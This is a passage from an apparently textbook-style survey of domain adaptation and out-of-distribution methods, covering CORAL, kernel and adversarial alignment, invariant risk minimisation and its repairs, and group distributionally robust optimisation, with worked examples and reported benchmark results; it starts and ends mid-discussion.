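An experiment in the 2016 chapter by Sun, Feng and Saenko suggests that the distance between covariances is an unreliable guide to accuracy. They trained object detectors on SLR photographs, tested them on webcam images, and took the background statistics (a covariance matrix and a mean) from various image collections. Statistics from the SLR photographs gave a mean average precision, a standard detection score, of 66.5%. Statistics from 10,000 images in PASCAL, a general photograph collection, gave 37.7%. Grey computer-generated images gave 62.1%, although their statistics were about twice as far as PASCAL's from those of the SLR and webcam images.

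### Unequal class proportions

CORAL can penalise a perfect feature when class proportions differ. Take a single feature that equals +1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one. Its variance is 1 minus the square of its mean:

| Share of positives | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The CORAL loss between these two domains is $(1-0.36)^2/4 = 0.1024$, even though this is the feature a developer would want. If the network keeps the values +1 and −1, it can reach zero loss only by misclassifying enough examples to make the variances match, and the error rates in the two domains then add up to at least 40%.

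The CORAL loss is zero between a domain with 90% positives and one with 10%, because the variance is 0.36 in both and only the means differ. A low loss is therefore no evidence that class proportions are similar.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies to any method that makes the feature distributions identical in two domains. The two error rates then add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. This divergence is 0.147 for the domains in the table, so the theorem's lower bound on the combined error is only 7.3%, well below the 40% that direct counting gives.

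They also trained an adversarial alignment method on pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose within the first 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving, so monitoring only the source would have missed the decline.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) examined the problem on a larger scale, with 13 adaptation methods and 560 pairs of source and target datasets. Most methods helped when class proportions were similar in the source and target. When they differed severely, all the popular methods except Noisy Student tended to do worse than training on the source alone.

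### Aligning class by class

The natural fix is to compare the domains within each class, which aims to make $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ equal across domains. In the example above, the feature is +1 for every positive and −1 for every negative in both domains, so the means and variances within each class already match and the penalty is zero.

The comparison has to include class means. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, but the positives occupy the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier on these features is wrong in one domain wherever it is right in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. The overall covariance is the same in both domains, so ordinary CORAL's loss is zero. Each class also has the same variance in both domains, so comparing covariances within each class doesn't reveal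 the reversal either, but comparing class means does.

Aligning by class requires class labels in every domain. Training domains normally have them, but the target domain in adaptation does not. Many methods therefore use *pseudo-labels*, the model's own predictions on the target examples (Zhang, 2021, *A Survey of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Recognition*). If the model mistakes half the target's camels for cows, the penalty will pull those camels' features towards those of the source's cows. Small batches also have too few examples per class to estimate a covariance matrix. With Office's 31 classes, a batch of 128 has about four examples per class.

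Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, avoid labelling individual target examples. They estimate how common each class is in the target and weight the source examples to match. Suppose the source is half positive and the classifier is right for 80% of each class, and it calls 74% of target examples positive. Let $w_+$ and $w_-$ be the weights for the two classes. Then

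$$0.4\,w_+ + 0.1\,w_- = 0.74, \qquad 0.1\,w_+ + 0.4\,w_- = 0.26,$$

where 0.4 and 0.1 are the shares of source examples with each combination of predicted and true class. The solution is $w_+ = 1.8$ and $w_- = 0.2$, which corresponds to a target with 90% positives. With these weights, the perfect feature has variance 0.36 in the source too, and its CORAL loss disappears. The calculation assumes that the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes in both domains, as it would if $P(\Phi \mid Y)$ were equal. If it is right less often in the target, the weights will be wrong.

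They tested the idea with adversarial alignment on a version of Office-Home missing 70% of the source images in half the classes. Ordinary alignment scored 51.8%, barely above the 51.3% for training without adaptation. Estimated weights raised the score to 57.6%, and the true weights raised it to 60.9%.

Garg and colleagues combine pseudo-labels with a similar correction. They balance the source classes, use pseudo-labels to balance the target classes in each pass through the data, and then adjust the classifier to the target's estimated class frequencies. This often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class proportions differed greatly, and changed it by less than half a point when they did not.

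### Wrong domain labels

Errors in the domain labels weaken the penalty, because they make the domains look more alike. Suppose two domains have equal size and equal feature means, with covariances $C_1$ and $C_2$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples in each carries the other's label. The covariances that the penalty compares are then mixtures, and their difference is

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)C_1 + \varepsilon C_2\big] - \big[\varepsilon C_1 + (1-\varepsilon)C_2\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)(C_1 - C_2).$$

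Squaring multiplies the CORAL loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. With 5% of the labels wrong, 81% of the loss remains. With 25% wrong, only a quarter remains, and at 50% nothing does, so training reduces to ERM apart from batch noise. (If the means differ, mixing adds the same term to both covariances, and the result is unchanged.)

A developer who knew that a quarter of the labels were wrong could multiply $\lambda$ by 4 to compensate, but this would also multiply the effect of batch noise by 4. If half the labels were wrong, no value of $\lambda$ would help.

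A low CORAL loss can mean either that the features are well aligned or that the domain labels are useless, so the failure is easy to miss. One check is to train with $\lambda = 0$ and measure the distance between the labelled domains. If it is no larger than the distance between two random batches from the same domain, the penalty has no domain difference to reduce. Sun and Saenko's hundredfold difference shows that their domain labels carried information.

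### Kernel and adversarial alignment

Two other families of methods compare more than covariances. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) passes every example through a fixed function $\phi$ and compares the averages:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i}\phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j}\phi(u_j)\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ are source features and $u_j$ target features. The developer chooses $\phi$ indirectly, through a *kernel*, a formula for the similarity of two examples. Sun and colleagues note that the kernel $(1+x^\top y)^2$ gives an objective similar to CORAL's. It compares means as well as products of pairs of features, so it would notice the difference between 90% and 10% positives that CORAL misses. Other kernels can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data.

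*Adversarial alignment* trains a second network, the discriminator, to predict the domain from the features, while the main network learns features that make this prediction fail. With a perfect discriminator, this amounts to minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the feature distributions. The method can therefore respond to any kind of difference between them, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as hard to train. When the discriminator becomes too confident, the gradients it passes back may oscillate or vanish.

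One proposal is to soften the domain labels, so that the discriminator's target is, say, 90% for the recorded domain instead of 100%. On PACS, a dataset of four image styles, this improved accuracy by more than 5 points when only 20% of the domain labels were correct. It also helped when images were assigned to domains at random. Random domains contain no information about style, so that gain must come from steadier training, not better alignment.

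Stronger alignment does not solve the class-proportion problem and may make it worse, because a method that detects every difference between domains will also detect differences in class frequencies. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring invariant features is too strict when the domains partly overlap, and gives examples in which ordinary training on the source does better. Zhao and colleagues' limit applies when the label distributions differ by more than the feature distributions, but *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that developers can't easily test for this in advance.

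## Invariant risk minimisation: one classifier that is optimal in every domain

CORAL's penalty compares features between domains and ignores the labels. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead compares how the features relate to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

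Without the constraint, this would be ERM on domains of equal size. Under the constraint, a new classifier trained on the same features from one domain alone would do no better in that domain than $w$. The problem has two levels because checking a single candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a separate optimisation in each domain.

With squared loss or cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the features. If $w$ may be any function, the constraint therefore holds exactly when $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi = h]$ is the same in all domains where the feature value $h$ occurs. Two domains with no feature values in common satisfy it automatically.

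### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,s),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,s),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The variance $s$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The task is to predict $Y$. The best coefficients in each domain depend on which variables the regression uses:

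| Variables used | Coefficients when $s=10$ | Coefficients when $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in both domains. Ordinary training does not find it, as we can see from the mean squared error of the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$:

$$s\,\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2.$$

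This is linear in $s$, so pooling two equally large domains gives the same result as a single domain with $s=15$. The best coefficients are then 0.0625 for $X_1$ and 0.9375 for $X_2$. Using $X_2$ cuts the pooled error from 15 to 0.94, so ERM relies on it heavily.

Minimising the error in the worst domain relies slightly more on $X_2$. The error grows with $s$, so the worst domain is always the one with $s=20$, and the coefficient on $X_2$ rises to 0.952. Subtracting a baseline from each domain's error can stop the noisier domain from dominating, but Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the solution still corresponds to some weighted average of the domain risks. Every such average here gives $X_2$ a coefficient of at least 0.909. If an intervention in a new domain fixed $X_2$ at one million, all these predictors would be wrong by more than 900,000, while the regression on $X_1$ would be unaffected.

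Matching feature distributions does not help either, because the variance of $X_1$ itself differs between the domains. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses the same regression to argue that searching for invariance can recover the process that generated $Y$.

### From IRM to IRMv1

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty on how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain. The squared distance between $w$ and the domain's own best classifier is a poor penalty because it can grow sharply as the representation gets closer to invariant. Suppose the features are $X_1$ and $cX_2$, and $w=(1,0)$ uses only the first. At $c=0$ the representation is invariant and the penalty is 0. At $c=0.01$, the best classifier for the domain with $s=10$ needs a coefficient of about 91 on the second feature to undo the scaling, so the penalty jumps to about 8,265. At $c=1$ it is only 1.65,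 so gradient descent would move away from the right answer, $c=0$.

Arjovsky and colleagues use the gradient of the risk instead. If the risk is convex in $w$, then $w$ is optimal exactly when the gradient is zero. In the example, the squared gradient is $400c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero as $c$ does.

Rescaling alone could still reduce this penalty. Dividing the features by 10 and multiplying $w$ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the gradient by 10 and the penalty by 100. Fixing $w$ and training only $\Phi$ prevents this, and loses nothing because $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling.

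The fixed classifier can even be the number 1. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor splits into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every domain exactly when multiplying its whole output by a constant cannot lower the risk in any domain. We can therefore treat the entire network as $\Phi$, multiply its output by a dummy classifier $w=1$, and penalise the squared gradient with respect to $w$:

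$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

For squared loss, the gradient is $2\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(\Phi - Y)]$. In the regression, it is zero for $aX_1+bX_2$ when

$$s\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b)+b^2=0.$$

This can hold for both $s=10$ and $s=20$ only if $b=0$, and then $a$ must be 0 or 1. The risk is lower at $a=1$, so IRMv1 with a large enough $\lambda$ recovers the causal regression from two domains.

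Squaring a gradient from one small batch overestimates the penalty, because the noise gets squared too. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gradients from two independent batches of the same domain. The product is correct on average but can be negative in a single step.

### How large the penalty must be

The two-feature version of Colored MNIST shows how to choose $\lambda$. The digit $D$, the colour $C$ and the label $Y$ are again +1 or −1. The average of $CY$ is then 0.6 in the domain with 80% colour agreement and 0.8 in the one with 90%. The average of $DY$ is 0.5 in both. Consider the best pooled predictor from each feature alone, with squared loss:

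| Predictor | Risks in the two domains | Gradients | Sum of risks | Sum of squared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7\,C$ | 0.65 and 0.37 | 0.14 and −0.14 | 1.02 | 0.0392 |
| $0.5\,D$ | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0 and 0 | 1.50 | 0 |

The colour predictor is too confident in the first domain and not confident enough in the second. Its total risk is 0.48 lower than the digit predictor's, so the digit predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds $0.48/0.0392$, or about 12. This comparison covers only these two predictors. A real network can also mix the features or shrink its outputs, so its threshold will differ.

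A very large $\lambda$ causes a different failure. In a finite sample, the digit's agreement with the label also varies slightly between domains. With about 7,500 images per domain, a typical error would make it 74.5% in one and 75.5% in the other, and the digit predictor's squared gradients would then sum to 0.0002. A network that always outputs 0 has no penalty and a total risk of 2, so it has a lower objective than the digit predictor once $\lambda$ exceeds 2,500.

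*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect with three domains. IRM learns the digit when given the exact probabilities, but after small changes to them, the only predictor that satisfies the constraints is one that always outputs zero. With two balanced classes, an average cross-entropy loss that stays near 0.69 in every domain is a sign of this collapse.

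### Wrong domain labels

Suppose a quarter of the examples in each domain carry the other domain's label. The averages of $CY$ move from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.65 and 0.75. The colour predictor's gradients shrink to ±0.07, and their squares sum to 0.0098, a quarter of the original sum. Its total risk is still 1.02, so $\lambda$ must now exceed about 49.

In general, a share $\varepsilon$ of swapped labels multiplies this penalty by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. As with CORAL, which has the same factor, a larger $\lambda$ can compensate only up to a point. In the example, the workable range of $\lambda$ narrows from 12–2,500 to 49–2,500. With 48% of the labels wrong, $\lambda$ must exceed about 7,650 to exclude the colour, but above 2,500 the constant zero already gives the lowest objective.

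As with CORAL, a penalty near zero can therefore mean that the domain labels are useless, and training once with $\lambda=0$ is a way to check.

### Results on Colored MNIST and on online comments

In the original 2019 experiment, IRMv1 reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain of Colored MNIST, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 73.0% for a model trained only on grey images. IRMv1 lost some accuracy in the training domains, where it scored 70.8%. It also had an unfair advantage because its settings were selected using accuracy in the test domain, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

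Later runs show how much the result depends on the details of training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) measured an accuracy of 62.8% for IRM, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points over ten runs. Minimising the loss of the worse training domain gave 15.2%, so it has the same weakness here as in the regression.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, got only 23% accuracy with the usual penalty. The loss was 0.69 in both training and testing, so the outputs had probably shrunk almost to zero while their signs still followed the colour. Accuracy rose to 66% with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which lets $\lambda$ stay moderate by adding a second term that builds up for as long as a constraint is violated.

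Gains on real text have been smaller. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxic comments. They selected comments so that whether a comment mentioned a demographic group matched whether it was toxic 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

| Group mentioned | ERM, test domain | IRM, test domain |
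|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% |
| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% |

They estimated that a fully invariant model could reach up to 80%. They also found that IRM had learned to use comment length, which had a stable relation to toxicity in these domains but does not make a comment toxic. An invariant feature need not be a cause, and it may stop working on a website whose users have different commenting habits.

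*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a case study in which IRM performed little better than ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It notes that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

### How many domains the linear guarantee needs

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems. The label must be a linear function of some hidden causes plus noise that is independent of them and averages zero. The inputs may be any linear scrambling of the causes and other variables, provided that a linear map can recover the causes. Suppose there are $d$ input features and the representation has rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of them. If it is invariant across more than

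$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training domains in *general position*, it is invariant across all the domains that the model allows. General position means, roughly, that each domain adds a constraint that does not follow from the others.

With 10 features, a representation of rank 5 needs 8 domains, and one of rank 1 needs 20. The formula gives 4 domains for the regression with $X_1$ and $X_2$, where 2 are enough, so it can overestimate the number needed. For images with thousands of pixels, it would give thousands of domains. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for non-linear representations.

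The domains also have to differ enough for the difference to show up in the data. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, tested IRMv1 on a regression with five causes and five effects of the label. They used a single number to set the noise in each of two training domains, keeping it at 0.2 in one and moving it closer to 0.2 in the other. The true coefficients are 1 for every cause and 0 for every effect.

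| Noise settings of the two domains | Squared error of the causes' coefficients | Squared error of the effects' coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 |

When the domains were most similar, IRMv1 estimated the coefficients of the causes less accurately than a model with every coefficient set to zero, which would have an error of 1.

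### Too few domains, and data far from the training set

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many domains IRM needs in a simple classification model. Some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while another $d_e$ "environmental" features have class averages that change between domains. With linear predictors and unlimited data, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more than $d_e$ domains. With $d_e$ or fewer, IRM's best solution uses environmental features, provided the domains' averages are linearly independent.

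An example with two hospitals and two environmental features, the brightness and contrast of an X-ray, shows why. The features vary independently with variance 1. Their averages for ill patients are given below, and those for healthy patients have the opposite signs.

| | Brightness | Contrast | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hospital B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hospital C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

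Neither feature is invariant across hospitals A and B, but their sum is, because the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. Adding the sum to the invariant features lowers the risk, so IRM uses it. If training included hospital C, neither the sum nor any other combination of the two features would be invariant across all three hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have far more environmental features than domains. They also show that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

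This count relies on features that vary continuously, so that one can tune a combination of them until it looks invariant. If the inputs take finitely many values, only finitely many different representations have to be ruled out. Kamath and colleagues prove that in that case two domains are almost always enough for IRM with an unrestricted classifier, as long as the probabilities depend very smoothly on whatever varies between domains.

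The second argument of Rosenfeld and colleagues concerns non-linear networks. They construct a predictor as follows:

1. Draw a ball around each training domain's average environmental features for each class, large enough to hold almost all of its examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, as ERM would.

Almost no training example falls outside the balls, so the IRM penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a new domain whose averages are far enough from those of the training domains, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features' relation to the label is strongly reversed in that domain, the predictor misclassifies nearly every example.

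The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on IRM's objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs domains that barely overlap. It doesn't work on Colored MNIST, because red and green versions of every digit occur in all three domains. Photographs from different cameras overlap much less, and Huh and Baidya found that neither IRMv1 nor their own method significantly outperformed ERM on the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues.

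### Non-invariant predictors that IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would lower the risk. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass this check without being invariant, even with unlimited data. In their example the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. For the predictor $aD + bC$, the gradient in a domain is zero when

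$$a^2+b^2+1.6\,ab\,m = 0.8\,a + m\,b,$$

where $m$ is the average of $CY$ in that domain. For two different values of $m$, this requires $1.6ab=b$ and $a^2+b^2=0.8a$. One solution is $0.8D$, which uses only the digit. Another is $0.625D+0.331C$. It satisfies the equation for every $m$, so no number of extra domains of this kind would rule it out.

The next table gives the squared loss of each predictor. (Kamath and colleagues halve the loss. Their figure for ERM in the test domain corresponds to 0.56, but their ERM predictor actually gives 0.61.)

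| Predictor | Colour agrees 80% (training) | Colour agrees 75% (training) | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Digit only | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

IRMv1 selects the mixed predictor because that predictor has a lower training loss than the one that uses only the digit. IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test domain, and raising $\lambda$ makes it rely more on the colour. The digit has the larger weight in all three predictors, so all three pick the right class 90% of the time in every domain. Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, so Huh and Baidya recommend comparing the loss between domains as well.

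The mixed solution exists only when the digit agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time, so it does not exist in the original Colored MNIST, where they agree 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on both versions, with 100 random choices of settings. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original version and about the same test loss on the new one, so the networks did not do as badly as the theory predicts.

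A large network can also satisfy the penalty by memorising. If its output equals the label for every training example, then $\Phi - Y$ is always zero and so is the gradient, whatever features the network used. Yoshida and Slavakis prove more generally that a low training loss puts an upper limit on the penalty. On Colored MNIST, they found that IRMv1's penalty fell almost to zero late in training, while its test accuracy stayed below that of their own method. Computing the penalty on held-out examples from the training domains would reveal pure memorisation, but not a spurious feature that looks invariant across those domains.

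IRM can choose the wrong predictor even when it has correctly identified the set of invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant features, one of which varies less in some domains and is less useful there. If that feature happens to be the more useful one in the training domains, IRM selects it, although the other has better worst-case performance.

### Repairs

*IRM Games*, the method of Ahuja and colleagues, removes the restriction to linear classifiers. Each domain gets its own classifier, and predictions use the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to reduce its own domain's risk, until changing any one of them alone cannot reduce its domain's risk further. At this equilibrium, the average must be optimal in every domain, because if another average were better for some domain, changing that domain's classifier alone could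 produce it. The proof requires that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Bounded weights violate this requirement, and an equilibrium on the boundary need not be invariant.

In the two-feature example, one domain's risk is lowest with a colour coefficient of 0.6 and the other's with 0.8, so one classifier tries to lower the average coefficient while the other tries to raise it. Ahuja and colleagues observed this kind of cycle on a coloured dataset of clothing images, where accuracy swung between 88% when the average relied on colour and 75% when it hardly did. They stopped training in the low phase, at an accuracy threshold they chose by looking at the curve. Accuracy in the test domain was then 70.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 55.3% and 12.4 points for IRM. On Colored MNIST, the best version scored 59.9%, slightly below IRM but again with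 much less variation.

*Meta-IRM* also keeps the two-level problem. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) take a trial training step on one domain, measure the adjusted model's loss on the others, and update the original model to reduce that loss. The method needs second derivatives, and an approximation that omits them takes less computation but performed worse.

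*Risk extrapolation* (REx) trains for equal risks across domains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this ties it less closely to a particular classifier. Yoshida and Slavakis explain the reasoning behind REx. Risk is linear in the data distribution, so one can compute the risk in some unseen domains by combining the known risks with some negative weights. For the colour predictor $0.7C$, the risks in the training domains are 0.65 and 0.37. The test domain of Colored MNIST corresponds to weights of 8 and −7, so the predictor's risk there is exactly $8\times0.65-7\times0.37=2.61$. One version of REx penalises the variance of the risks, and another minimises the worst risk over a range of such combinations.

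REx rejects the mixed predictor that IRMv1 accepts, because the predictor's losses differ between the training domains. But REx can also reject a good predictor if the label is noisier in some domains than in others. In the regression, predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ gives an error of 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y=X_2$ gives an error of 1 in both, so REx selects the spurious variable.

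Huh and Baidya trace IRMv1's failure to its indirect condition. A zero gradient makes $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$ equal to $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi^2]$ in each domain, but both sides can vary between domains. Their reciprocal objective, MRI, requires $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi \mid Y]$ to be the same in every domain, and its practical version requires the same of $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$. For $aD+bC$ this means $b=0$, which removes the colour.

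On a version of Colored MNIST with 90% digit agreement, this objective reached a test loss of 0.29 with the augmented Lagrangian, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1. Accuracy was about 90% for both. The method assumes that the label and the invariant features have the same distributions in every domain. The regression problem violates this assumption, which leaves only the constant zero predictor.

The table shows which linear predictor each condition selects in the three examples, if it holds exactly:

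| Condition | Digit 75%, colour 80% and 90% | Digit 90%, colour 80% and 75% | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, unrestricted classifier | digit | digit | $X_1$ |
| IRMv1 | digit | digit and colour | $X_1$ |
| REx | digit | digit | $X_2$ |
| Huh and Baidya | digit | digit | always 0 |

The choice between them therefore depends on whether the amount of noise or the distribution of the label changes between domains.

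Yoshida and Slavakis address domains that are too similar. They square the gradient for each example before averaging, which makes the penalty linear in the data distribution. They can then extrapolate the penalty with negative weights, as REx does with risks, or add the penalty's variance across domains. In the regression with noise settings of 0.2 and 1, extrapolation cut the error in the causes' coefficients from 0.80 to 0.22. Adding the variance worked better for image networks and raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, where the domains are image styles, the gain was only 0.4 points.

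Their penalty is no longer zero for an invariant predictor when the labels are noisy. In the two-feature example, it is 0.75 in both domains for the digit predictor, and 1.27 in one domain and 0.73 in the other for the colour predictor. The penalty therefore discourages errors in general as well as differences between domains.

All of these repairs still need informative domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to REx and similar objectives, and Huh and Baidya's guarantee for the linear case also requires more domains than spurious features. Extrapolation can magnify a small difference between domains, but it will magnify sampling noise if that is the only difference.

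## Group distributionally robust optimisation: training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Unlike CORAL and IRM, it sets no condition on the features.

### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $q_1,\dots,q_m$ be non-negative weights that add up to 1. The objective is

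$$\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_{g=1}^m q_g L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

The left side takes the worst case over every mixture of the groups. It equals the right side because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, which is highest when all the weight is on the worst group.

Sagawa and colleagues give the test errors of an ERM model on each group in Waterbirds:

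| Group | Share of training set | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 21% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 40% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 5% |

The error is about 3% on the training mixture, 17% on an equal mixture of the four groups and 40% on the worst mixture, which contains only waterbirds on land.

Other robust objectives take the worst case over all distributions close to the training data, without using groups. Sagawa and colleagues argue that this can make a model too pessimistic, because it is trained to handle implausible distributions. Groups restrict the worst case to shifts that the developer has reason to expect. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model makes predictions without one.

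### The online algorithm

The worst group can change as the model learns, so training has to update the weights and the model together. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues repeats five steps:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group.
2. Draw an example from that group and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply the group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
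4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Take a gradient step on $\ell$, with the size of the step multiplied by $q_g$.

Step 1 draws each group with equal probability so that the gradient steps reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$ on average. If examples were drawn from the pooled data instead, only 1.2% would be waterbirds on land, and the model would learn much less from them than their weight is meant to ensure.

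The weight update is easiest to follow in its full-batch form, which uses the average loss of each group. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal weights and a step size of 0.5. The update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.1}\approx1.105$ and $e^{0.5}\approx1.649$, and dividing by the sum gives

$$q_1=\frac{1.105}{1.105+1.649}\approx0.40,\qquad q_2=\frac{1.649}{1.105+1.649}\approx0.60.$$

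If the losses never changed, the second group would have 98% of the weight after ten updates. Normally its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. With a step size of 0, the weights would stay equal, and the method would reduce to ordinary reweighting.

If a group's loss stays high whatever the model learns, for example because its labels are noisier, the group weights keep moving towards that group. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) shows this in speech pretraining, where the groups are four versions of the prediction task. All the weight went to the hardest version until the researchers added a penalty that kept some weight on the others.

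An earlier algorithm gave extra weight only to the groups with the highest losses at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. However, *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results from both algorithms with a slightly different implementation.

When the loss is convex, the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, so taking four times as many steps halves the bound. This guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

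### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can often fit its whole training set. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, so the average and worst-group losses are both near their minimum, and changing the group weights makes little difference. The remaining errors occur only on new examples, which the training objective does not include.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for linear models with more parameters than examples. If ERM and group DRO start from the same point and training with squared loss reaches zero error, they end with exactly the same parameters.

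A model with three parameters and two training examples shows why. Let the inputs be $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, with labels 1 and −1. Every gradient step adds multiples of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the parameters, so if they start at zero, they always have the form $(a,\,b,\,a+b)$. Fitting both labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, and the only solution is $a=1$, $b=-1$. The group weights affect only how quickly training reaches this solution.

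Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, provided the weights settle at values above zero. They also prove that regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably less well.

### Results with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds and two larger datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions, so a model may treat them as a sign of contradiction.

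They limited the fit in two ways. One was a much stronger ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised the multiplier from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the image datasets or three through MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group test accuracy:

| Training | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
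|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
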